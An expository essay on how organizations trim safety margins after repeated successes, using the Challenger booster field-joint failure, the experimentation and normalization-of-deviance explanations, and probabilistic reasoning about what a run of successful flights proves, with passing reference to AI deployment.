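# Shrinking safety margins after each success: rational experimentation, the Challenger launches and AI deployment

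## Safety margins and the two explanations of how they shrink

Organizations that operate hazardous technology tend to start with more strength, backup or testing than they expect to need, then trim the excess as operations succeed. Sometimes they keep trimming until something fails. Two well-known explanations of this pattern grew out of the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One treats the trimming as learning by experiment, sensible at each step, while the other treats it as a change in what a group of engineers and managers regarded as normal. The choice between them matters beyond spaceflight because companies that release AI systems in steps, basing each release on how the last one went, could fall into the same pattern.

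### Margin and limit

A system's limit is the point at which it fails, and its safety margin is the distance between that limit and the conditions in which people operate it. A bridge that carries trucks of up to 20 tonnes and would give way at 60 has a margin of 40 tonnes. Engineers often quote the ratio instead, which here is a "safety factor" of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman used a bridge of this kind to explain that the safety factor allows for loads heavier than planned, unforeseen extra loads, and hidden flaws in the material.

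The bridge's 60-tonne limit is calculated. If the steel is poor, the real limit might be 45 tonnes, and a driver crossing the bridge would notice nothing. In the cases discussed here, nobody knows the limit in advance, so people know their operating conditions fairly exactly but can only estimate their margin.

The highway department can shrink the margin by raising the permitted weight to 25 tonnes or by building the next bridge with thinner beams. Both save money, and someone always has a reason to propose them, because an unused margin looks like waste. The cost of the extra steel appears in the accounts from the first day, but its benefit is preventing a collapse. That benefit is hard to see, because on an ordinary day a bridge with 40 tonnes to spare looks the same as one with five. After ten years of 20-tonne trucks, an accountant can truthfully report that two-thirds of the calculated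 strength has never been used. But those ten years also provide no evidence that the spare strength exists, since no truck has been heavy enough to test it.

The size of a safety margin depends on what people count as failure. Suppose a beam in Feynman's bridge cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load. Feynman said that the bridge would then have no safety factor, because its designers had not meant the beams to crack. NASA officials had reasoned differently about the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Hot gas had eaten away a third of the radius of a ring, and they argued that the ring could take three times as much erosion and so had a safety factor of three.

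Feynman found something similar in the shuttle's main engines. As far as he could reconstruct it, the original rule was that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA would allow in service. For one set of turbine blades, NASA later allowed 1,375 seconds at full power, although engineers had already found a crack at that running time. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure. Some at NASA proposed counting only blades that had broken right through. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and the calculated margin was larger without any change to the blades.

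### The field joint and the loss of Challenger

Two solid rocket boosters, built by the contractor Morton Thiokol, gave the shuttle most of its thrust at liftoff. Workers at the launch site stacked each motor from four segments, and engineers called the joints made there field joints. At each joint, a lip on the upper segment, called the tang, slid into a channel on the rim of the lower segment, called the clevis. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster in the gap between tang and clevis, with putty on the inner side to keep hot gas away from them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the pressure of the burning fuel at ignition was supposed to push on the putty and compress the air ahead of it, and that air would then drive the first ring into the gap and seal it. The ring had to seal very early,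 because the same pressure was prying the joint open. The gap at the first ring could widen by 0.029 inches, nearly all of it within six-tenths of a second. The second ring was a backup. NASA and Thiokol did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings at all, but it had done so on several flights before Challenger's last.

Challenger lifted off from the Kennedy Space Center at 11:38 a.m. on January 28, 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The air temperature was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at the next coldest launch, and the Commission estimated that the coldest part of the lowest field joint on the right booster was at about 28°F. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In tests, a compressed O-ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F, and the Commission thought the rings in this joint had probably not kept up with the gap as it widened. Smoke came out of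 the joint 0.678 seconds after ignition. At about 58 seconds a flame appeared at the same place, and the escaping gas then breached the large external fuel tank. The vehicle began to break up at 73 seconds. Aerodynamic forces tore apart the shuttle itself, and CBS News reported that the crew cabin hit the Atlantic at more than 200 miles an hour. All seven people aboard died.

Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching at temperatures below 53°F. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The Commission found that the physical cause was a faulty joint design, "unacceptably sensitive" to temperature and other factors, including the dimensions of the parts and wear from reuse.

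### The experimentation argument

Twenty-four shuttle flights had preceded this one without the loss of a crew. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, an article in a management journal, argued that such a record changes what decision-makers believe about their chances next time. Their name for what follows is organizational fine-tuning: repeated adjustments that cut cost or raise output in the light of experience. (In AI, "fine-tuning" means the further training of an already trained model on additional data, which has nothing to do with the organizational kind.) Reduced to premises, the argument runs like this:

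1. The first design is cautious. Engineers who face something new leave a wide margin, because they know that they may be wrong.
2. The limit is unknown. Calculation and testing narrow the range in which it may lie without fixing the point.
3. Success is evidence. Each time the system works, a sensible observer should think it somewhat more likely to work again in the same conditions.
4. A smaller margin pays. It saves money or time, or allows heavier loads and more frequent flights.
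5. Only failure reveals the limit. A success shows that the limit lies somewhere beyond the conditions just tried, and leaves open how far beyond.

An organization that learns from its record and cares about cost will therefore cut its margin, see the cut succeed, and cut again, even if nobody there is stupid or reckless. Starbuck and Milliken concluded that this fine-tuning makes success less likely and continues until a serious failure occurs.

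The fourth premise is hard to doubt, but the first fits the booster less well than it seems to. The Presidential Commission traced the whole problem back to a faulty joint design, so the margin may have been thin from the start while Thiokol believed it was wide. The design looked cautious because Thiokol had based it on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever produced, and put two O-rings in each joint where the Titan had one. An organization that overestimates its margin in this way can reach the limit after very few cuts, or after none.

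The fifth premise is too strong. Feynman described the usual way of developing an aircraft engine, in which engineers first test the materials, then the separate parts, until they understand how each one fails. These tests also reveal limits through failure, but the failure is confined to a part on a test rig, such as a bearing. People can also learn about the limit from damage that stops short of disaster, if they read it as a warning. The premise fully applies only where nobody can cheaply test the parts to failure beforehand, or where the people in charge see the damage and draw no conclusion from it.

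The premises also do not determine how far an organization will cut its margins. One that gave enough weight to the loss of a crew could rightly stop with some margin left, without ever finding out where the limit was. The premises lead to a serious failure only if people's estimate of the danger also stays low, or keeps falling, while the danger itself rises. To explain this, Starbuck and Milliken pointed not only to evidence but also to gradual acclimatization, in which people pay less attention to a signal they have seen many times without harm, and to the partly inconsistent goals of engineers and managers. Neither of these additions is a form of rational learning. Whether better reasoning could have prevented the outcome depends largely on how much of the explanation rests on learning and how much on the two additions.

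### The cultural explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered the rival explanation in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that over years of flights, the people who worked on the boosters came to define O-ring damage as normal and acceptable, even though it departed from the performance they had expected. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, and Hond summarizes its sources as production pressures, poor communication and workplace culture. On this view, the managers' group had already judged flying with the damage to be an acceptable risk, so the managers who approved the launch were not knowingly reducing the safety margin to achieve savings or learn something.

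The two processes look much the same from outside. The safety margin shrinks, nothing goes wrong, the margin shrinks again, and then there is an accident. They differ in what the participants thought they were doing, and so in what might have stopped them. A better estimate of the risk can influence people who know they are taking one, but it may have little effect on a group that no longer sees a risk.

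### Three separate questions

Arguments about Challenger often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether each step was reasonable, whether the series of steps was reasonable, and whether anyone was to blame.

Whether a step was reasonable depends on what the people taking it knew. The Presidential Commission called the decision to launch flawed, and reported that those who made it did not know about the recent history of O-ring trouble, Thiokol's first written recommendation against launching below 53°F, or its engineers' continued objections after their managers had changed position. So the launch may look defensible given what the top officials knew, but not given what the engineers knew. The size of the step also matters. Launching at 15 degrees below all previous experience was a large step, and successes in warm weather were weak evidence that it was safe. One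 can judge a launch in mild weather after a flight with slight erosion more kindly and still fault the decision to launch on January 28.

A series of steps can be unreasonable even if each one looks acceptable on its own, because small risks accumulate. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, by managers. At a constant 1 in 100, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 percent, in 25 flights and about 63 percent in 100 flights. If the safety margin also shrinks along the way, the risk per flight rises and these totals are higher.

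Often nobody has to decide on the program as a whole. Under NASA's policy manuals, one objective of a review held before each launch was to establish the configuration of the flight "particularly as it differs from previous missions." Comparison with recent missions will reveal a sudden change but can miss a gradual one, since each flight differs only a little from the one before. The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time."

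Whether the managers were to blame is a separate question from whether they decided well, because people can follow every rule in good faith and still decide badly. Hond recounts that Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct and, from the Commission's report, expected to find calculating managers who broke rules. The documents in the National Archives showed instead that NASA had a clear structure for making decisions and consistently followed it. If Vaughan read them correctly, the charge of misconduct against individual managers is much weaker than it first appeared. That does not make the decisions any better, and Vaughan still describes the disaster as the result of a mistake that was "socially organized and systematically produced." Similarly, even if the experimentation argument shows that each reduction of the margin was a fair bet at the time, it does not follow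 that the whole sequence was a fair bet, or that a manager who kept a warning from the people deciding on the launch did nothing wrong.

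## How organizational fine-tuning wears a margin down

Whether cutting a safety margin is a fair bet depends partly on what people can infer from earlier successes. Starbuck and Milliken describe three theories people hold about this. They thought NASA's engineers and managers had acted on one, and that outsiders came to believe another after the Challenger accident.

### Three theories about success

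In 1986, people still had a great deal to learn from each shuttle launch, because the estimates of the shuttle's failure rate that Feynman collected inside NASA differed by a factor of a thousand. The simplest theory, that a success leaves the next attempt with the same chance as the last, therefore did not fit the shuttle. It is true of dice, and nearly true of a machine that people have run often enough to know its failure rate, as long as nobody alters the machine or how they run it.

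A more pessimistic theory is that success makes the next success less likely because people relax. They inspect less thoroughly and move their best staff to other work. Failure has the opposite effect because it frightens people into taking care. This complacency theory fits activities where the outcome depends on steady effort and people can slacken without immediate penalty.

According to the competence theory, success makes further success more likely because it shows that the people and equipment can do the job. This holds when the outcome was in real doubt beforehand and the next attempt closely resembles the last. Practice can also make people more competent. *Organizational Learning*, a research review by Levitt and March (1988), gives aircraft production as the classic case. If the first airframe has a direct labor cost of C₁, the nth costs about C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where a is a constant that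 varies between industries and products. With a = 0.32, every doubling of total output cuts the labor cost of an airframe by about a fifth. Researchers have found similar curves in many products, firms and countries, so organizations often have good reason to expect to improve with experience.

Starbuck and Milliken think NASA acted on the competence theory. Their companion chapter on what managers notice, *Executives Perceptual Filters* (1988), describes how years of overcoming technical obstacles had made NASA's staff confident that they could keep doing so. As more flights went well, the staff grew complacent about technical problems and came to regard the shuttle as "operational," meaning safe enough to carry ordinary citizens such as senators and schoolteachers.

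Hindsight partly explains why outsiders turned to the complacency theory after the accident. Starbuck and Milliken write that people who know something ended badly look for the wrong action that caused it, then for the flawed analysis behind the action, and then for the inaccurate perception behind the analysis. The Presidential Commission found rules that NASA should have enforced and communication channels that it should have used. But NASA had bent the same rules and ignored the same channels before earlier flights, and no participant called this a mistake when those flights succeeded. Finding laxity only after the accident therefore does not show that laxity had increased.

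The competence and complacency theories can still both be right. Each 20-tonne truck that crosses a bridge safely is a reason for more confidence that the bridge can carry 20 tonnes. If the highway department then allows 25-tonne trucks because of that confidence, the chance of a safe crossing may fall, even though everyone reasoned soundly about the old load. Organizational fine-tuning depends on people applying confidence gained under one set of conditions to another.

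### From a padded design to the next cut

The process starts with a cautious first design, though its safety margins may be uneven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that Thiokol had borrowed the Titan design partly to save money and speed up development. Thiokol added an O-ring, but the insulation of neighboring cases fitted together more loosely than in the Titan, where the tight fit helped keep gas away from the ring. The new joint would therefore have seemed safer than the Titan's if judged only by its number of O-rings.

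Engineers and managers then want different things from the design. Engineers are responsible for making the system work, so they defend its margins. Managers are responsible for the budget, schedule and output, so they have to look for savings, and unused margins are an obvious target. Neither group is behaving badly. A program that kept every margin its engineers wanted might never fly, and extra material adds dangers too, since a heavier part puts more load on whatever supports it.

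Engineers who expect managers to cut their safety margins ask for larger margins than they think necessary. Suppose they think a bridge for 20-tonne trucks should hold 60 tonnes, and that managers usually cut a quarter of the strength they request. They ask for 80 tonnes, expecting to get 60. Managers who have noticed the habit cut half instead, and the bridge holds 40. Managers also can no longer tell from a request how much strength the engineers consider necessary, so when engineers insist on a margin the bridge needs, managers have reason to treat it as another inflated request.

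Hierarchy weakens the engineers' position further. Starbuck (1996), in *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies*, cites research showing that people pay more attention to messages from their superiors than from their subordinates, and that the messages reaching the top enhance good news and suppress bad news. A manager several levels up is therefore likely to hear more about a successful operation than about an engineer's unease.

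But engineers cut margins too. A NASA magazine article (2013), drawing on the engineering historian Henry Petroski, describes how success encourages engineers to reduce margins, both to lower costs and to make designs more elegant. A designer with no manager to satisfy might do the same. So the conflict between engineers and managers may better explain what happens to objections than why anyone proposes cuts.

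A proposed cut to a safety margin usually comes with a plausible reason. Someone has new test data, a better way of calculating loads, or a cheaper material with the same rated strength, and recent operations have gone well. The organization makes the cut, and the next operation succeeds too. People may then conclude more from that success than it supports. After the first shuttle flight, Vaughan writes, the analysis of the booster joints affirmed the judgment that the joint was an acceptable risk, the decision to fix problems instead of redesigning it, and a growing belief in redundancy. But a flight tests a backup ring only if the first ring fails, so the flight may have strengthened people's faith in a backup it hadn't tested.

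### Acclimatization

Success also affects what people notice. In their companion chapter, Starbuck and Milliken draw on laboratory research into perception. In the 1830s E. H. Weber studied how well people could pick the heavier of two weights, and proposed that the smallest difference they can detect is a roughly constant percentage of the weight. The psychologist Harry Helson later argued that experience gives people a neutral standard, which he called an adaptation level, and that they overlook whatever is close to it.

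These findings suggest how a large change can go unnoticed if it happens in small steps. Suppose people compare each reading with the one before and notice only differences of more than 10 percent. Fifteen successive increases of 5 percent will more than double the reading, but people will notice none of them.

Engineers, however, measure wear and record it, and anyone who plots the fifteen readings will see them rise. Familiarity can also sharpen attention, because people who know a field well detect subtle changes that newcomers miss. Starbuck and Milliken accept that experience makes people notice some things less and others more. Much then depends on what people consider their job to watch. On the morning of the Challenger launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice noticed very low temperatures on the boosters but did not report them because temperature was not relevant to its assignment.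 Acclimatization therefore best explains why people who have the figures do not treat them as news, but it does not explain why nobody goes back and plots them.

Long lists of critical items also stop guiding attention. NASA listed the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle so that people would take special care over them. This works when the list picks out a few parts from many. If it covers hundreds, no manager can treat each one as an emergency, and flight after flight succeeds with all of them still on the list. Starbuck and Milliken observe that before the accident, the booster's faults were only a few among many design characteristics. NASA had classified some of these as dangerous without regarding them as errors.

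More paperwork may not help. Starbuck and Milliken describe a division of the Koppers Company that bought a computer system in the late 1950s to produce weekly and monthly reports on its plants. The reports contained large errors, some of them deliberate, but headquarters staff did not notice because they paid the reports almost no attention.

### Experiments that are hard to read

In Starbuck and Milliken's view, each cut is also an experiment, because nobody can be sure of the result until the system runs. But organizations make many changes at once and have no unchanged system for comparison. If an organization can make or skip each of ten changes, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the next operation tries only one. If it succeeds, people know that this combination did not cross the limit under that day's conditions, but not which changes used up part of the margin or whether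 one change weakened the system while another strengthened it.

Levitt and March found the same weakness in organizational learning generally. When people make small changes frequently, they alter a situation before anyone has understood it, and the likely result is random drift, not improvement. They propose making changes less often and one at a time. Their advice on the size of each change is mixed, because smaller changes can make a situation easier to understand but large ones make better experiments. For anyone approaching an unknown limit, a large step has a clearer effect but is also more likely to end in disaster. The solution, where one exists, is to take the large step somewhere that failure would do little harm, such as a test stand.

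According to Starbuck, people who know that they are experimenting tend to design their trials so that a failure will do little harm, watch the results carefully, and have less personal stake in looking successful. One of his examples is Spencer Silver, a chemist at 3M, who put far more of one ingredient into an adhesive than conventional wisdom allowed. A failure would probably have wasted only a batch of glue. Silver got an adhesive that sticks without bonding tightly, which 3M eventually used for Post-it notes. Organizational fine-tuning has the uncertainty of an experiment but often lacks these precautions, because the people doing it believe that they are improving a system that already works.

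### Learning when everything works

Research on organizational learning also suggests why a wide margin can mislead people. According to Levitt and March, organizations store the lessons of experience in routines, which are the rules, procedures and shared beliefs that outlast the individuals who follow them. People are more likely to repeat a routine after success and less likely to after failure. This works badly when the outcome hardly depends on what they did. It leads to what Levitt and March call superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about what caused what. In an organization that always succeeds, every routine in use gets some of the credit, and early, fairly arbitrary choices largely determine which routines those are.

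A system with a wide safety margin will work whether its inspectors are careful or careless, so years of success seem to justify careless inspection as much as careful inspection. Over time the organization may come to depend on the margin to cover for bad habits without anyone knowing it. When someone trims the margin because nobody seems to have needed it, those habits become dangerous.

Costs are much easier to learn about than safety margins, so even an organization that studied both with equal care would probably find savings faster than it found out how close it was to the limit.

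The way organizations judge success adds to the problem. Levitt and March note that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either, so an operation that barely succeeded may count the same as one that was never in danger. People also change how they measure success, much as some at NASA proposed to count only turbine blades that had broken right through as failures. And because organizations promote managers whose projects have gone well, their top executives tend to overestimate how well they can control risks.

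Levitt and March reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Starbuck and Milliken's fine-tuning theory, which requires success to encourage change. They hold that success makes managers more confident about taking risks but in most other ways discourages experimentation, because people settle into routines that work. The conflict largely disappears when we consider which targets an organization is missing. When operations are safe but late and expensive, managers have little reason to look for safer methods and strong reasons to look for cheaper ones. They keep the basic design, which has a good record, and trim the margins around it. If this is right, trimming should go fastest in organizations that have a clean safety record but miss their budgets or schedules, and more slowly in those that meet all their targets. Researchers could test this prediction.

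### Does trimming continue until a serious failure?

Starbuck and Milliken's claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs is hard to test as stated. An organization that is still cutting its margins and has not failed does not refute the claim, because it may fail later. A program that ends without a serious failure does not refute it either, because it might have failed if it had run another year. To test the claim, a researcher would have to choose a period and define "cut" and "serious failure" in advance. The claim would be doubtful if many organizations had cut their margins after successes, without knowing where the limit was, and then stopped voluntarily without a serious failure.

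Accident investigations cannot supply this evidence, because they leave out the organizations that stopped in time. Starbuck and his colleagues met a similar problem when they looked for the abnormalities that drive a few organizations into crisis. They concluded that crises and successes come from substantially the same processes, as Starbuck and Milliken recount in the companion chapter. If so, an investigator who finds trimming before an accident learns little about its dangers until someone has also looked for it in organizations that prospered.

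Some organizations will probably stop cutting their safety margins. Later cuts may save less than earlier ones, a regulator or insurer may object, or visible damage may alarm someone with the authority to stop the cuts. But a run of successes does not indicate where to stop, so the reason for stopping has to come from somewhere else. The history in NASA's article also suggests that the cutting may resume after a failure. Engineers and managers cut back on safety measures to save money, the cutbacks and overconfidence lead to failures, and the failures bring renewed attention to reliability. If the new checks raise costs, as earlier ones did, the pressure to economize returns.

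### Are disasters necessary to halt it?

Starbuck and Milliken also suggested that organizations may need disasters to halt the process. Even after many small changes have produced a plausible but mistaken interpretation, and people have grown used to the warning signs, a disaster is hard to describe as a success. The suggestion would be wrong if organizations regularly stopped in time by other means, and much weaker if disasters often failed to stop them.

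Levitt and March describe one possible substitute for learning from disasters. Where serious accidents are too rare to learn from, people can construct hypothetical histories, for example by working out how a near miss could have become an accident. They have to imagine part of the story and may get it wrong, but they can discuss it with less of the conflict over responsibility and liability that follows a real accident.

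Starbuck later collected several examples of people learning slowly or badly from disasters. After a fatal boiler explosion on an American steamboat in 1816, boilers blew up on 230 more American steamboats over the next thirty years. Congress required inspections in 1838 but provided no inspectors, and it did not require owners to withdraw a boat that failed. It did not create an agency with enforcement powers until 1852. A dangerous practice can therefore persist for decades despite repeated disasters, although the count of explosions does not show whether steamboats were becoming more or less dangerous, since that depends on how many were running.

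The blackout of November 9, 1965, which cut off New York City's electricity for thirteen hours, drew a quicker response, but experts disagreed about the lesson. Some wanted weaker links between power companies so that a fault could not spread. Others, who prevailed, wanted stronger links so that companies could help one another. Large blackouts followed in 1967 and 1977, and 1981 had more power outages than any year before it. A failure in a complicated system can be as hard to interpret as a success, because people can see that something was wrong without agreeing on what to change.

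Levitt and March observe that people who favored a policy often conclude from its failure that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. Sweden's navy spent years dropping depth charges on suspected Soviet submarines and never captured one in a hunt. Its leaders blamed the disadvantage of a small country facing a powerful opponent. In 1995 the defense chief announced that minks made sounds similar to those of submarines and that most of the intruders had probably been animals. A seal expert had suggested in 1987 that the navy was chasing young seals, but Starbuck thinks the Defense Ministry may have been unable to admit the possibility until a different party governed the country. If a disaster stops an organization from trimming its safety margins partly by discrediting the people who defended the trimming, the organization might get some of the same benefit without an accident by changing who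 reviews its record.

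## What a run of successes proves

By late January 1986, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. How much confidence that record justified in the 25th flight depends on whether the 25th resembled the others. In the simplest case it did, and every flight carried the same unknown risk.

### Twenty-four successes at a fixed margin

The oldest answer is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose that before the first trial, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. After n successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 24 successes in 24 trials, the chance that the next one fails is therefore 1 in 26, or about 3.8 percent.

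By the same formula, the chance of losing the first shuttle was 1 in 2, and nobody at NASA believed that. The record of other rockets was a better starting point. Feynman reports that a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. We can treat this record as one failure in 25 imaginary firings and add the 48 real firings from the first 24 shuttle flights, which used two boosters each. The chance of a booster failure on the 25th flight is then 1 in 37.

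Statisticians also have a method that requires no starting belief. They find the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still have at least a 5 percent chance, called the 95 percent upper bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, an article on small medical trials, gives this bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n trials without a failure, which is 11.7 percent for 24 flights. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug safety specialists use, the rule of three, which estimates the bound by dividing three by the number of patients. For 24 flights this gives 12.5 percent.

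The 12 percent is the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, whereas Laplace's 1 in 26 is the probability that the next flight fails, given a particular starting belief. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings," although people commonly base decisions on either.

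Both figures are far above the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, but the record did not refute that estimate. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, the chance of 24 straight successes was 0.99²⁴, or 78.6 percent. If the managers were right, it was 99.98 percent. The record was only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. A reviewer who began with 50 percent confidence in each figure should have ended with 56 percent confidence in the managers'. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers', so it outweighed all the earlier successes.

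By the rule of three, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000. At one flight a day, that would take more than 800 years. About 300 such flights would have cast serious doubt on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but they would have been almost as consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 as with 1 in 100,000. The shuttle flew only 135 times, and two of those flights ended in disaster (Jones, 2019, *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*).

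The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a type of car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was as safe as the average driver. Someone who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver would need only 69 million. The lower figure depends heavily on that prior belief, which needs evidence of its own.

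*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found this to be true of very reliable systems generally. In one of its examples, an assessor who wants to conclude from a test that a system's typical time to failure is 1,000 times as long as the test must essentially believe this before the test begins. The managers' confidence in the shuttle likewise did not come from its flights. Jones reports that a contractor's study had put the boosters' failure rate at about 1 in 40, but its NASA sponsor chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 as an "engineering judgment." NASA's internal analysis used 1 in 100,000.

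Suppose, though, that a reviewer gave the managers' figure a 90 percent chance of being right and the engineers' figure 10 percent. The chance of losing the next shuttle would be 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10 percent chance that the engineers are right. Twenty-four successful flights would lower the estimate only to about 1 in 1,200. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) makes the same argument about newly certified aircraft and other critical systems. If an assessor is 80 percent confident that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 100,000 per run, and makes cautious assumptions about the other 20 percent, the assessor needs 1,000 accident-free runs to justify even 1 in 10,000.

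NASA's own retrospective estimate, Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), used 30 years of flight experience to calculate the risk at earlier dates and found that it had not improved appreciably over the first 25 flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. At a constant risk of 1 in 12, NASA had about a 12 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so its record would have been lucky but not extraordinary. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that just before the Challenger launch, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. These calculations show that a very dangerous vehicle can complete 24 flights without a loss, but they rely on knowledge of both shuttle accidents, so they do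 not show what a reviewer in 1986 should have believed.

### When the margin shrinks

Hamlin also found that trading safety margin for performance could raise the risk. Organizations make such trades when they fine-tune, so the next attempt may be riskier than the earlier ones.

Suppose that the system's limit is a fixed load. Nobody knows where it lies, but people have beliefs about it. Let S(x) be the probability, as they judge it beforehand, that the limit lies above load x. The system has now worked at x, and someone proposes to raise the load to y. The system will fail only if the limit lies between the two. The step risk, which is the probability that the next reduction of the margin crosses the limit given that all earlier ones did not, is therefore:

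step risk = 1 − S(y)/S(x)

Dividing by S(x) takes account of the success at x, which rules out every limit below x.

The results depend on the shape of S. Let the load start at 0 and rise by 0.1 at a time, and consider three beliefs about the limit. Under a uniform belief, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so S(x) = 1 − x. Under an exponential belief, S(x) = e⁻ˣ. Under a long-tailed belief, S(x) = 1/(1 + x), which leaves, for example, a 1 in 10 chance that the limit is above 9.

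| Step in load | Uniform | Exponential | Long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 11.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50.0% | 9.5% | 5.3% |

With the uniform belief, each success makes the next step riskier. People are sure that the system cannot survive a load above 1, so each success narrows the range where the limit could lie, and a step of the same size covers a larger share of that range. With the long-tailed belief, people do not know even roughly how strong the system is, so a success is mainly evidence that it is one of the strong ones, and the next step becomes safer. With the exponential belief, the two effects cancel.

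The long-tailed belief is less contrived than it may look, because Littlewood and Strigini arrived at the same formula for an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will survive a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Here the "load" is running time, and each further hour is slightly safer than the one before.

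Starbuck and Milliken's conclusion that fine-tuning makes success less likely therefore holds under the uniform belief but not under the long-tailed one, at least for any single step. Under the long-tailed belief, however, a system whose operators take ten steps, from 0 to 1, has only a 50 percent chance of surviving them all, even though each step is safer than the last. An organization that looked only at the next step would see its odds improve each time, even if the system was about to fail.

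Nor can people tell from the successes which belief was right. The chance of getting through the first four steps is 60 percent under the uniform belief and 71 percent under the long-tailed one. Four successes therefore favor the long-tailed belief by a factor of only 1.19, which is even weaker than the shuttle record's support for the managers. Whether success justifies more confidence depends on what people had reason to believe about the limit before they began, and they have to get those reasons from somewhere else, such as tests to destruction or the behavior of similar systems. (How big a step is worth taking depends on the possible gains and losses as well.)

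NASA had some knowledge of this kind about the O-rings. Feynman mentions an experiment in which a ring failed when cut to a depth of one radius. With the depth of erosion as the load, there was a known ceiling, as in the uniform case, and deeper erosion left less room below it. But nobody set the depth of erosion the way a highway department sets the weight of trucks. The depth varied between flights and joints for reasons NASA did not understand. A flight could therefore go wrong even if nobody had changed anything, and a reviewer would have had to consider the risk of an ordinary flight as well as the risk of the next step.

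### Evidence from easier conditions

If a system's limit is fixed, one success at a given load is as informative about that limit as a thousand. Further successes, like repeated truck crossings of the bridge, make people surer that the system can cope with wind, frost and wear at that load, but they do little to show that it can carry more. A long record at a wide margin can therefore look like strong evidence that a narrower margin is safe, even though almost all of it concerns reliability at the wide one.

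Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, examine how much of an old operating record should count after conditions change. They say existing practice often counts either all of the record or none of it, and they look for a cautious figure in between. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. Adverse situations such as rain and poor visibility make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor also begins 80 percent confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations in each season, and wants to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 in summer.

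Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provided about as much evidence as 120 in summer. If the car had also handled 200 summer situations without failing, the winter record raised the assessor's confidence from 84.4 percent to 89.9 percent. More winter driving would have added little, because it could not resolve the remaining doubt about whether winter was a good guide to summer.

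This was a favorable case because the car did not change and the assessor had weather and traffic data suggesting that the new conditions were easier. An organization that cuts a safety margin usually moves into conditions that it has reason to think are harder. It therefore cannot assume that the new conditions are no worse, and the winter record counted as evidence only because of that assumption. The exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 depends on the numbers chosen for the example, so it does not carry over to other cases. For a cut in the margin, there may be no defensible exchange rate without separate knowledge of how the system fails.

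### Feynman's objection and the best reply

Feynman objected that in NASA's reviews before each launch, people often accepted the fact that a risk "was flown before without failure" as an argument for taking it again. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Surviving a shot in Russian roulette does not make the next one safer. If the cylinder of a six-shot revolver is spun before every shot, the risk stays at 1 in 6. If it is spun only before the first shot, the risk rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5, then 1 in 4, as it does under a uniform belief, where the failure point is equally likely to be at any of six steps.

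In Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, the player knows that there is a bullet in the gun. When people are unsure whether a system has a dangerous fault, a clean record is real evidence that it does not. If someone thinks it equally likely that a six-chamber revolver is empty or holds one bullet, and then hears 24 clicks with a spin before each, they should conclude that the chance of a bullet is only about 1 percent.

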